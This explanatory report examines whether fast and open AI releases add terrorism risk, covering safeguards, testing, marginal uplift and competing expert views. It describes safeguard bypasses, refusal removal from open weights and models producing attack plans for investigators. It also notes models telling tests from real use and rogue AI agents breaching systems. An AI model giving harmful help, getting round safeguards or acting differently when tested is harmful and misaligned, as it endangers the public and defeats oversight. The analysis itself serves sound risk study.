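# Does the rapid release of AI models create new terrorism risks?

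## How AI models are released and what their safeguards do

General-purpose AI models are programs that answer questions, write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build the strongest models release new versions every few weeks or months, and some publish the model files for anyone to download. Security researchers disagree about what this means for terrorism. Some think that fast and open release leaves too little time for safety testing and makes usable help available to people who want to kill. Others think that extremists were already capable, that AI mostly saves them time, and that its added effect is hard to measure. Understanding how models are released and how safeguards limit harmful answers helps in judging these views.

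### From training to release

Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material. They then train a model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and refine the model with further rounds of training. The result is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. This file can be copied for almost nothing. Building a leading model from scratch, however, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

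Most people use an AI model through a service, in which a company such as OpenAI connects the model's weights to a chat window, web search, filters and other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the service around it. Some safeguards are built into the weights, but those in the surrounding software are not included in a copy of the weights.

A closed model is available only through a service its developer runs, either a chat application or a connection for other companies' software. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor, block, change or cut off access. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used this control after it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past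 the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, trained a new filter and restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model. Many people call such models "open source", though most developers withhold the training data and code. Publishing the weights lets researchers inspect the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of small languages adapt it. But while a developer can open a closed model at any time, it cannot reverse that decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk. Hosting sites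 can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on other sites and private machines.

Some releases fall between these two approaches. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in steps. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and finally it released the weights. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released its next flagship after Fable 5 in two versions with identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes Fable 5.1 as the general version, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which has some of those safeguards relaxed, is available only to vetted people and organisations. A developer can limit access to the version with relaxed safeguards only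 if it keeps the weights private.

### The layers of safeguards

Every known safeguard fails some of the time, so developers stack several, an approach they call defence in depth. The earliest layer is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues find that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. That would make it more promising against biological weapons, which draw on a specialised science, than against vehicle or knife attacks, which rely mostly on everyday knowledge.

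Trained refusals are the safeguard that users know best. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate well. Developers also attack their own models and train them to withstand the attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the production filters off, sending it harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly about 94.7 percent of the time, and about 99.5 percent once Anthropic added the standing instructions that its consumer chat service gives the model. The remaining responses were harmful compliance, which means that the model answered a harmful request instead of refusing it. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failures discouraged the act but still contained procedural detail.

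Input and output filters are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. For cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets slightly past them is still unlikely to reach anything harmful. Anthropic says the filter it added to Fable 5 in June stops the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also flags ordinary programming work more often than before.

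Developers can monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across multiple exchanges and close the accounts involved. They can also treat some users more cautiously than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. As a last resort, a developer can withdraw access for one account or for everyone.

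Even combined, these safeguards leave gaps. No AI system can be fully secured, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit agency. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards of major models released up to July 2025 about half the time, a rate that had been falling. These figures are old by the field's standards and cover skilled attackers, so they are weak evidence of what a typical extremist could do.

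Once someone downloads the weights, the layers fare very differently.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Applies | Still applies, but does not cover information the user supplies |
| Trained refusals | Apply | Apply until someone modifies the model |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Run only if whoever operates the model keeps them on |
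| Account monitoring | Developer can spot misuse and close accounts | Developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal or repair | Takes effect for every user | Existing copies stay as they are unless their owners update them |

So the developer's only protections are the limits on what the model learned and its training to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues consider the refusal training fragile because people who have the weights can undo it. The result is a safeguard-stripped model, an open-weight model modified to no longer refuse harmful requests. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can run its own filters and identity checks. Anyone who wants to avoid these checks has to run the model privately, which takes a lot of computing power for the largest models.

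### Testing before release

Before a model is released, testers examine what it could do for someone who means harm and whether its safeguards would stop that person. To measure dangerous abilities, Anthropic uses a version without trained refusals, because refusals would hide much of what the model can do. Experts and non-experts work with this version on weapons scenarios, and automated tests cover individual scientific tasks. To measure the safeguards, testers try to break them on the version the public will get. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity questions. It obtained useful information on two of them, both dual-use.

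The company that wants to release a model does most of this testing itself. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations and brought in outside testers for parts of the rest. Government bodies also test safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's. The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings, according to an OpenAI statement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

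An open-weight model needs a harsher test, one that covers the most dangerous version someone could make from it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained copies for harmful purposes and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. Pre-release testing of any kind may also miss a dangerous ability, largely regardless of how much time testers have, because models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

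For terrorism, what companies test matters as much as how rigorously they test it. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks describing how they test and control their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Companies mostly leave guns, vehicles and homemade explosives to their ordinary refusal tests. Anthropic's refusal tests include targeted violence, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles requests for help with planning violent attacks more safely than its predecessor did. However, refusal tests measure whether a model answers, not whether its answer would help someone carry out an attack.

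### Attackers and attacks

Governments have never agreed on one definition of terrorism. Here the term means violence or serious disruption, or a credible threat of either, by people acting outside any state who want to frighten a population or coerce a government for political, religious or ideological ends. This definition excludes sabotage by a foreign intelligence service and crime for profit. Strictly, it also excludes a mass shooting by someone with no cause to advance, although such a person might ask a chatbot much the same questions as a terrorist would.

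A lone actor plans or carries out an attack without direction from a group, though they may have absorbed a group's propaganda. An organised group can divide the work, raise money, train recruits and consult experienced members. A chatbot might provide some of the advice that a lone actor cannot get from experienced comrades. A group with its own experts gains less from such advice, but it is more likely to have the people and equipment to modify a large downloaded model.

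The obstacles to an attack depend on its type. Conventional attacks use guns, explosives, vehicles, knives or drones, and some of these need almost no technical knowledge. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks need a great deal. *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that someone must also physically produce the agent, which takes laboratory equipment and practical skill. Cyberattacks are carried out on computers, so a model can perform steps itself, whereas in other attacks it could only advise. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Evidence that AI helps hackers is therefore weak evidence that it would help someone carry out a bombing.

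### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could get without it. Suppose someone wants to fix a slipping bicycle chain. Free videos explain the repair, so a chatbot that repeats their instructions, however clearly, provides about zero marginal uplift. If the chatbot looks at a photograph and spots a bent part that the videos never mention, and the repair would have failed without that help, the uplift is the difference between failure and success. For a professional mechanic asking the same question, the uplift might be only five minutes saved.

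Whether a model adds risk depends on what one counts as already available. In Anthropic's expert trials, a score of zero means that the model added nothing useful to textbooks and a simple web search. When the company reviewed the Amazon report on Fable 5, it compared the model with other models instead. It found that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack. By that comparison, the bypass added nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the method is fair.

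Judging each new model against earlier ones has a weakness when releases come quickly. Each model raises the baseline for the next, so Bengio and colleagues warn that a long series of releases can greatly increase risk even if no single release looks alarming. The starting point for the comparison also matters. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no existing model helped with CBRN tasks more than information on the internet did. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because, after testing, they could no longer rule out meaningful help with biological weapons.

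### Three meanings of a "new" risk

A new risk can mean an attack that was impossible before, and the clearest candidate is a biological or chemical weapon that nobody has yet made. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for this risk if it can replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need. The company judges that Mythos 5.1 does not meet it, partly because it produces few original ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch.

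Advice from an AI model could also make ordinary attacks succeed more often or kill more people. Even with the same weapon, an attacker might choose a better time and place or make fewer mistakes in preparation. This effect is hard to detect because investigators rarely know how an attack would have gone without the advice.

AI models can also enable more people to attempt an attack. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. As a precaution, the company treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed that threshold. The barrier to attacks with conventional weapons was already low, so a model can't lower it as much.

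People on both sides of the argument often confuse these meanings. Some lone actors give up when preparation takes too long, so AI that only saves extremists time may lead to more attacks without creating a new kind of attack.

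## The case that fast and open release creates new terrorism risks

In September 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, convened UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts during the UN General Assembly. Its summary of the event, *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), opens with the claim that the rapid development and deployment of language models present new risks to peace and security. Counterterrorism specialists, AI researchers and the UK's former reviewer of terrorism law hold versions of this view. They disagree about which attacks to expect and who is likely to carry them out, but most of their arguments rely on parts of the same chain of premises.

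### A chain of six premises

Developers compete to release stronger models, and each generation can provide more information that an attacker could use. Competition also leaves less time for testing, so models are released with undiscovered faults in their safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so copies of the faulty version remain in use. Terrorists adopt tools that are cheap and easy to use, and AI models are becoming both. Attacks will therefore become more frequent or more deadly.

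| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation of models knows more | Factual | Tests of dangerous abilities in successive models |
| Competition shortens testing | Factual, about why companies act as they do | Testing and release dates, and testers' accounts |
| Poorly tested safeguards fail | Factual | Rates of harmful compliance, set against the time developers spent on testing |
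| Developers cannot recall published weights | Factual and hardly disputed | How widely copies spread, and what their owners can change |
| Terrorists adopt what is cheap and easy | Generalisation from past behaviour | Court cases, interviews with former members, known plots |
| Attacks become more frequent or more deadly | Forecast | Studies of marginal uplift, and trends in attacks |

The argument combines a complaint about speed with one about openness. Someone could accept that published weights are dangerous while doubting that developers test too quickly. And if extra testing time did little to improve safeguards, models might still help terrorists however slowly they were released. The two complaints reinforce each other, because faults that hurried testers miss are much harder to fix once people have downloaded the weights.

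Few people dispute that models are becoming more knowledgeable. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) said that open-weight models with leading capabilities were arriving "every few weeks", only a few months behind closed ones. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, points out that developers cannot easily avoid the risk. A model that reasons like a trained chemist could help an attacker for the same reason that it helps students and companies.

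The evidence that competition shortens testing is more indirect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive racing as an AI risk that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, but this is a definition the researchers gave the experts, not a measurement. Some of the competitors also think the race is too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism and urged slower gains in capability, as Blanchette and Vaast recount in *Cyber attacks?* (2026). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, according to Pazzanese in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), which suggests that competition does not always keep companies from slowing down. These statements show that people who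 know the work are worried, but not how much testing time any particular model lost.

Plenty of evidence shows that safeguards fail. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (CBS News, 2026) reports that three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) cites a November 2026 GAO finding that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for GAO investigators. But neither result shows that releasing the models quickly caused the failures. A developer could test a model for a year and still release one that gives harmful help. To establish the connection, researchers would have to compare similar models that were tested for different lengths of time.

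Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technologies to highly sophisticated ones. They see this as a reason to doubt the more dramatic forecasts about AI. Tech Against Terrorism accepts the history but draws the opposite conclusion. A model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware costs little to use, needs no account and leaves no record with a company, so terrorists should want one by the sceptics' own criteria.

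This reply works better for small models than for the strongest ones. Most individuals lack the computing power to run the largest models, and removing a model's refusals can also make its other answers worse. The model an attacker can run may therefore not be very reliable, and reliability is also one of the sceptics' criteria.

The forecast about attacks does not necessarily follow from the other premises, because terrorists could adopt AI widely and use it mainly for translation and posters. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is right, no single release will produce a visible jump in attacks. A few months without a rise in attacks after a release would then be weak evidence that the model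 is harmless, but it would also be hard to attribute a later rise to the pace of releases.

### Willingness and small nudges

Tech Against Terrorism puts less weight on a model's knowledge than on how readily the model complies with harmful requests. In its view, knowledge limits the help a model could give, and compliance determines how much of that help a user receives. Developers can't remove all dangerous knowledge from a strong model, but they can test and improve its safeguards between releases, so the organisation thinks it fair to judge them mainly on safeguards. It considers open-weight models valuable but objects to publishing powerful ones before anybody has checked how easily their safeguards can be removed.

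Tech Against Terrorism's argument about marginal uplift concerns people who are radicalising alone, meaning that they are coming to support violence without a group around them. Over weeks of conversation, a model might help such a person justify a choice of target, talk him out of a doubt, correct a misunderstanding or simply treat his plan as a serious project. Each contribution is small, and some might score zero in a comparison with a web search, but together they could matter a great deal. A common reply to warnings about AI is that the same information was already on the internet. Tech Against Terrorism thinks people who give this reply are imagining a single disclosure that makes someone able to carry out an attack.

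To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a person drifting towards violence has to get past ten obstacles, such as fear, second thoughts and failed preparations, and has an 80 percent chance of passing each. About 11 percent of such people would pass all ten. If a chatbot raised the chance to 85 percent at every obstacle, about 20 percent would. Nearly twice as many people would reach the point of attacking, even though no single piece of help looked important.

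The result depends on how much of the process the chatbot affects. If it helped with only two obstacles out of ten, the share would rise from 11 percent to 12 percent. A model that discouraged users enough to lower each chance to 75 percent would instead cut the share to about 6 percent. Willingness is therefore as important as Tech Against Terrorism thinks it is, but the overall effect of chatbots on lone actors could be good or bad.

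Nobody has measured these nudges well. Tech Against Terrorism's own first test asked models single questions with no follow-up, which shows whether a model will answer but not how months of conversation affect a person. The right comparison is also hard to find. People who radicalise alone often spend time in online forums and chat groups where other users encourage them, so the uplift from a chatbot is only the encouragement it adds. That could be large for someone who has no such company or who would never have confided in a stranger.

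### The UK reviewer's warnings

Jonathan Hall, a senior barrister, worried about the same kind of person. He was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an official who examines how the country's terrorism laws work and reports to Parliament, until his term ended in November 2026. In July 2025, he wrote in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) that terrorists will exploit generative AI's ability to create text, images and sounds. He assessed whether existing terrorism law was adequate to deal with seven categories of possible harm.

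Hall's concerns included propaganda, attack planning and disinformation that might trigger violence, according to the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* (2025). He also found that terrorist chatbots already existed. Their makers presented them as fun or satirical, but they would promote terrorism if given the right prompts. Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that Hall thought AI could make terrorists "more sophisticated with less effort" and called chatbot radicalisation "the most difficult problem".

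Part of the difficulty is legal. Police can arrest a human recruiter who encourages someone to commit an attack, but Hall wrote in 2024 that only humans can commit terrorism offences and that it is hard to identify anyone legally responsible for what a chatbot generates (*Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots*, Irish Examiner, 2024). He considered Britain's new Online Safety Act unsuited to generative AI, and his 2025 report suggested a new offence to help fill the gap.

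In an earlier interview quoted in Harrison Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*, Hall said that AI-enabled attacks were "probably round the corner" and that terrorists tend to adopt technology early, giving 3D-printed guns and cryptocurrency as examples. His view and that of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin can both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because extremists may try many new tools early and keep only those that prove cheap and reliable.

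Hall's reports are stronger evidence that terrorists will use AI than that fast release makes matters worse. His job was to find gaps in the law, which deserve attention even if the number of attacks never rises. A chatbot also doesn't need advanced scientific knowledge to flatter a lonely user and agree with his grievances. Models that are several years old can already do that, so testing the next one for longer would leave much of the problem in place. Stronger models could still make it worse if they are more persuasive or remember more about each user.

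### A pre-mortem of the first major attack

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, and his co-authors consider much larger attacks in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and work backwards to find out why. Here the failure is a major cyber, biological or chemical attack in which AI helped the attackers. The paper examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, at different stages of a model's life, could contribute to such an attack.

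A pre-mortem looks for decisions along the way that someone could have made differently, while the chain of premises alone makes competition seem to lead to attacks almost by itself. Casper told Pazzanese that the authors hoped to help prevent such an event or, if one happens, to better inform the discussion afterwards so that it does not happen a second or third time.

In the pre-mortem, an incident is major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. These figures were chosen because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones to define critical incidents or risks. A fixed threshold makes it possible to check a prediction later, but it leaves out a lot of terrorism. A shooting that killed 14 people and seriously injured 20 would not count, even if a chatbot had planned all of it. A hundred such shootings would not count either, if each were treated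 as a separate incident. Small nudges to lone actors could therefore cause many deaths without producing a major incident.

The paper concludes with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur, along with two hypothetical scenarios. Only an attack could test the predictions, because they concern how it would happen, not whether it will.

In the interview, Casper described two things he thinks people can already predict. One is the type of attack. He expects serious harm to come from the biological, chemical and cyber risks that companies and governments already focus on. A mass-casualty bombing or drone attack planned with AI would count against this prediction.

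He also expects that the model involved will probably be either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. This prediction is informative only if people agree beforehand on which closed models are well protected, because after an attack they would be inclined to describe any closed model that had helped as poorly safeguarded. The case for including open-weight models is clearer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that freely available models will drive many of the risks short of human extinction, because they are highly effective and generally receive less scrutiny than the big laboratories' products.

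Casper said that recent events did not prompt the project, though they had made the public and policymakers take AI risks more seriously. Earlier in 2026, rogue AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government computer systems. These breaches are evidence that models can do damage and that developers do not fully control them, but not of what terrorists want or are able to do. Antonia Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, has studied terrorists' use of AI by interviewing former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram.

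### Better conventional attacks

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, thinks this attention to extreme weapons misses the most likely danger. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), he points out that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Chemical and biological terrorist attacks have been rare, and no one has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear one. He therefore expects terrorists to use AI mostly to make conventional attacks more effective, and he wants AI companies to take conventional attacks as seriously as CBRN threats.

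Brobst argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons why terrorist attacks fail, and that easier access to information can help terrorists overcome both. He imagines militants in Africa who capture a heavy machine gun that none of them can operate. They use AI to translate a Russian manual and an English video into their own language, Bambara. The gun then helps them capture more weapons, which they learn to use in the same way. The information was already public, but the militants could not understand it without translation. How much AI adds depends on whether they could have used an ordinary translation tool or found a former soldier to teach them.

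Brobst illustrates the stakes with two pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombers killed 5 people, while the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168. The San Bernardino attackers killed 14, while the Islamic State attackers in Paris killed 130. He attributes the difference within each pair largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

His own account of the two bombings only partly supports this. The Oklahoma City bombers drew on weapons manuals and a white-supremacist novel, and the Boston bombers followed instructions in an al-Qaeda magazine. But the Oklahoma City bombers also drew on military training, which is supervised practice that a chatbot can only partly replace. Their bomb weighed thousands of pounds, so they needed money, a vehicle and a place to work unnoticed. They set it off beside an occupied office building, part of which collapsed. With the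 same knowledge and a different target, they might have killed far fewer people.

The dates also weaken Brobst's argument. The Oklahoma City attack took place in 1995, when few people used the web, and the Boston attack in 2013, when most Americans did. The later bombers had access to far more information but built much smaller weapons. Brobst could reasonably reply that a chatbot does more than a web page because it can pick out what matters, explain it and correct a user's mistakes. But coaching would then be the important factor, and comparing the two attacks does not test its effect.

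Knowledge explains even less of the difference between the San Bernardino and Paris attacks. They took place within three weeks of each other in late 2015, so both sets of attackers had access to the same public information. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting. In Paris, three teams struck several places on the same evening, and the Islamic State had trained some of the men in Syria. AI might help two people plan more carefully, but it could not supply the additional people needed to form three teams.

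Still, the gaps are so wide that knowledge would matter even if it explained only a small part of them. Closing a tenth of the gap between Boston and Oklahoma City would mean about 16 more deaths, over three times the number killed in Boston. Brobst's point about failed attacks does not depend on the pairs. If a model's advice rescued plots that would otherwise have collapsed, more attacks would succeed, even if none was nearly as deadly as the Paris attacks. Broekaert and Clarke, two terrorism researchers who consider the more apocalyptic forecasts overdone, also think that tools that make attacks easier to plan and prepare are especially useful to decentralised jihadist groups and the people they inspire. Failed plots would provide a better test than famous massacres, because investigators often know what went wrong and could assess how many of those mistakes a chatbot would have caught.

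## The case that extremists were already capable and AI adds little

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who study protective security at Coventry University, think analysts too often imagine a catastrophe instead of asking what terrorists want from a tool. In May 2026 they reviewed the main ways other researchers expected terrorists to use generative AI. They concluded that it speeds up several things extremists already do, but found little evidence that it lets them do anything new.

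### What a tool offers its user

The three researchers use affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something an environment lets an animal do. The same tree can be a refuge from predators, a source of food or a lookout post, depending on who is using it and what they need.

People also find uses for technology that its designers did not intend. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, came across the Memopark, a small Swiss timer that reminded drivers when their parking was about to expire. The timer was not advanced, but it was cheap and reliable, and the group used it in many deadly bombs.

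Users can also be wrong about what a tool can do. A "false affordance" is something a tool appears to offer but does not, as when a chatbot gives clear, confident instructions that are wrong. An answer that alarms a tester may therefore be worthless to an attacker. But the Memopark is also a reason for caution about AI, because the bombers found a use for it that nobody had been looking for, and extremists could do the same with a chatbot.

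### Two checklists

In 2007 Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who study how to prevent crime by removing opportunities for it, listed nine qualities, with initials that spell MURDEROUS, that make an attack method attractive to terrorists. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, later proposed ten qualities of the technologies most useful to violent groups. Glazzard and colleagues sort all 19 qualities into three categories.

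| Category | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the tool can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability: how easily a terrorist can use it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect: what it achieves | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

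Chatbots are readily available, since many are free or cheap and using one takes no training. But internet access is limited in some countries that face severe terrorist threats. In 2025, only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique were online. This is a bigger obstacle for isolated individuals than for organisations, which need only one member with a connection.

Chatbots have a mixed result on capability. They are versatile, but they sometimes make things up, and a user without expertise may not notice. Anyone who plans an attack with a closed model reveals the plan to the company that runs it. The effect of a chatbot is harder to judge because it destroys nothing by itself. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either checklist, so a high score is only a rough guide to what terrorists will adopt.

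Tech Against Terrorism replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware meets the sceptics' own criteria. This holds up against both lists, because such a model does well where a closed chatbot does badly. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks terrorists will not want these models, but it does less to answer the claim that they will gain only efficiency from them, because most items on the lists concern a tool's convenience and few concern how much it adds. To show that stripped models make terrorists more dangerous, Tech Against Terrorism needs evidence on the third category, effect.

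### Faster work, few new abilities

Glazzard and colleagues see the clearest gains from AI in propaganda, where extremists can produce more text, images and translations, more quickly and at lower cost. This may not win them more recruits, because everyone else can also produce more material to compete for the same limited attention, and most people resist messages that contradict what they already believe. Jihadist groups face a further difficulty because their supporters look to religious scholars and scripture for authority and may dismiss material made by a machine.

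On recruitment, the three argue that people become terrorists through a messy process that depends heavily on other people. They found no study showing that terrorists had used AI to target susceptible people with tailored propaganda, and no account of how a chatbot could automate the whole process. These findings are weaker evidence against the small nudges that worry Tech Against Terrorism, because a chatbot could push someone further towards terrorism without automating the process, and researchers would have trouble detecting it.

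A model can also speed up research on a target, but attackers have been able to study buildings through online maps, photographs and drones for years. It is reasonable to conclude that AI only makes reconnaissance more efficient, but there is little evidence for this because few researchers have studied it. A review of the literature on AI and terrorism covered 28 studies, and only one addressed the value of better access to information, and only in passing.

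Glazzard and colleagues found many attack scenarios but no demonstrated path from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown weapon. Terrorists usually innovate by finding new uses for ordinary objects. In July 2026, two months after their review, Juelich published interviews in which former Boko Haram members described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Operational use is no longer hypothetical, but AI may only help the group do faster what it could already do.

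Some older reasons for doubting that AI adds much are now weaker. Wells (2024) also concluded, in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?*, that generative AI mostly improved what terrorists could already do. He thought its other benefits were overstated, partly because models made up so much information and partly because building a full recruiting chatbot took more computing power and skill than most terrorists had. But he said this could change if the technology advanced significantly, and it has since done so. Sceptical arguments based on people, materials and motives are now stronger than those based on the models' faults.

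### What terrorists do without AI

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 attacks in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). The 20 deadliest attacks all took place in sub-Saharan Africa. In most of them, large groups of armed men overran military camps or killed villagers and worshippers, sometimes with machetes. The deadliest killed about 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso. One attack began with a suicide car bomb, and in another the attackers used a drone to watch a barracks beforehand. None of the 20 involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

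Attackers in Western countries killed 57 people that year, also with simple methods that do not require AI. A man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14. A father and son shot 15 people dead at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach. In Manchester, a man with a car and a knife killed two members of a synagogue. Hamas also used methods that do not require AI when it killed 1,150 people in its attack on Israel on October 7, 2023.

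The New Orleans attacker used new technology, but the kind anyone can buy or rent. Broekaert and Clarke recount in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that he scouted the area with smart glasses and used a peer-to-peer rental service. His truck was electric, and he may have chosen it because it was quiet. These choices fit Cronin's list well, and most of the harm still came from driving a heavy vehicle at people.

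Sceptics could also cite the fall in terrorism deaths, though it is weak evidence about the effect of AI. Deaths peaked at 10,882 in 2015, years before the first popular chatbots. They fell from 8,654 in 2023 to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest total since the data begin in 2007, while AI models were improving and spreading. But about 99 percent of the deaths in 2025 occurred in countries affected by conflict, where wars and the strategies of armed groups matter far more than software. In Burkina Faso, for instance, civilian deaths fell by 84 percent in a year, while jihadists in the region were trying to win over the population and blockading cities. Deaths in the West rose by 280 percent, but mostly because of a few large attacks, so that rise is weak evidence about AI too.

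The same data show that armed groups in Colombia carried out 77 drone attacks in 2024 and 2025, drawing on methods they had seen in the war in Ukraine. This is a reason for sceptics to be cautious, because terrorists may prefer proven tools but can quickly adopt a new one once others have shown that it works.

### Why weapons programmes failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, made the most thorough attempt of any terrorist group to produce biological weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built its own production facilities. The head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. The cult sprayed large amounts of what it believed to be deadly material from trucks and a rooftop, but apparently harmed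 no one.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated why the cult's biological weapons program failed, with help from former insiders, some of whom were on death row. The likeliest explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous organism. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with one, because its staff lacked practical experience with bacteria and its methods of producing and spreading the material were crude. The cult's leader concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

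The cult had more success with chemistry. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). At the launch of his team's study, Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written guidance from a chatbot would be more useful for chemical weapons than for biological ones, though the user would still need the training.

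Al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan was much smaller. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) describes it as a mildly serious effort that produced nothing. The group paid a microbiologist with a doctorate to buy equipment and obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed. It gave the laboratory work to a man with a bachelor's degree whose experience was in routine medical tests.

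In 2015 Islamic State became the first terrorist group to make a chemical warfare agent, sulphur mustard, since Aum made sarin about 22 years earlier. Leitenberg thinks controlling Mosul, a large city, probably helped because the group could work there undisturbed and had the income to buy supplies. Even so, the agent was of poor quality, the quantities were small and very few casualties were reported.

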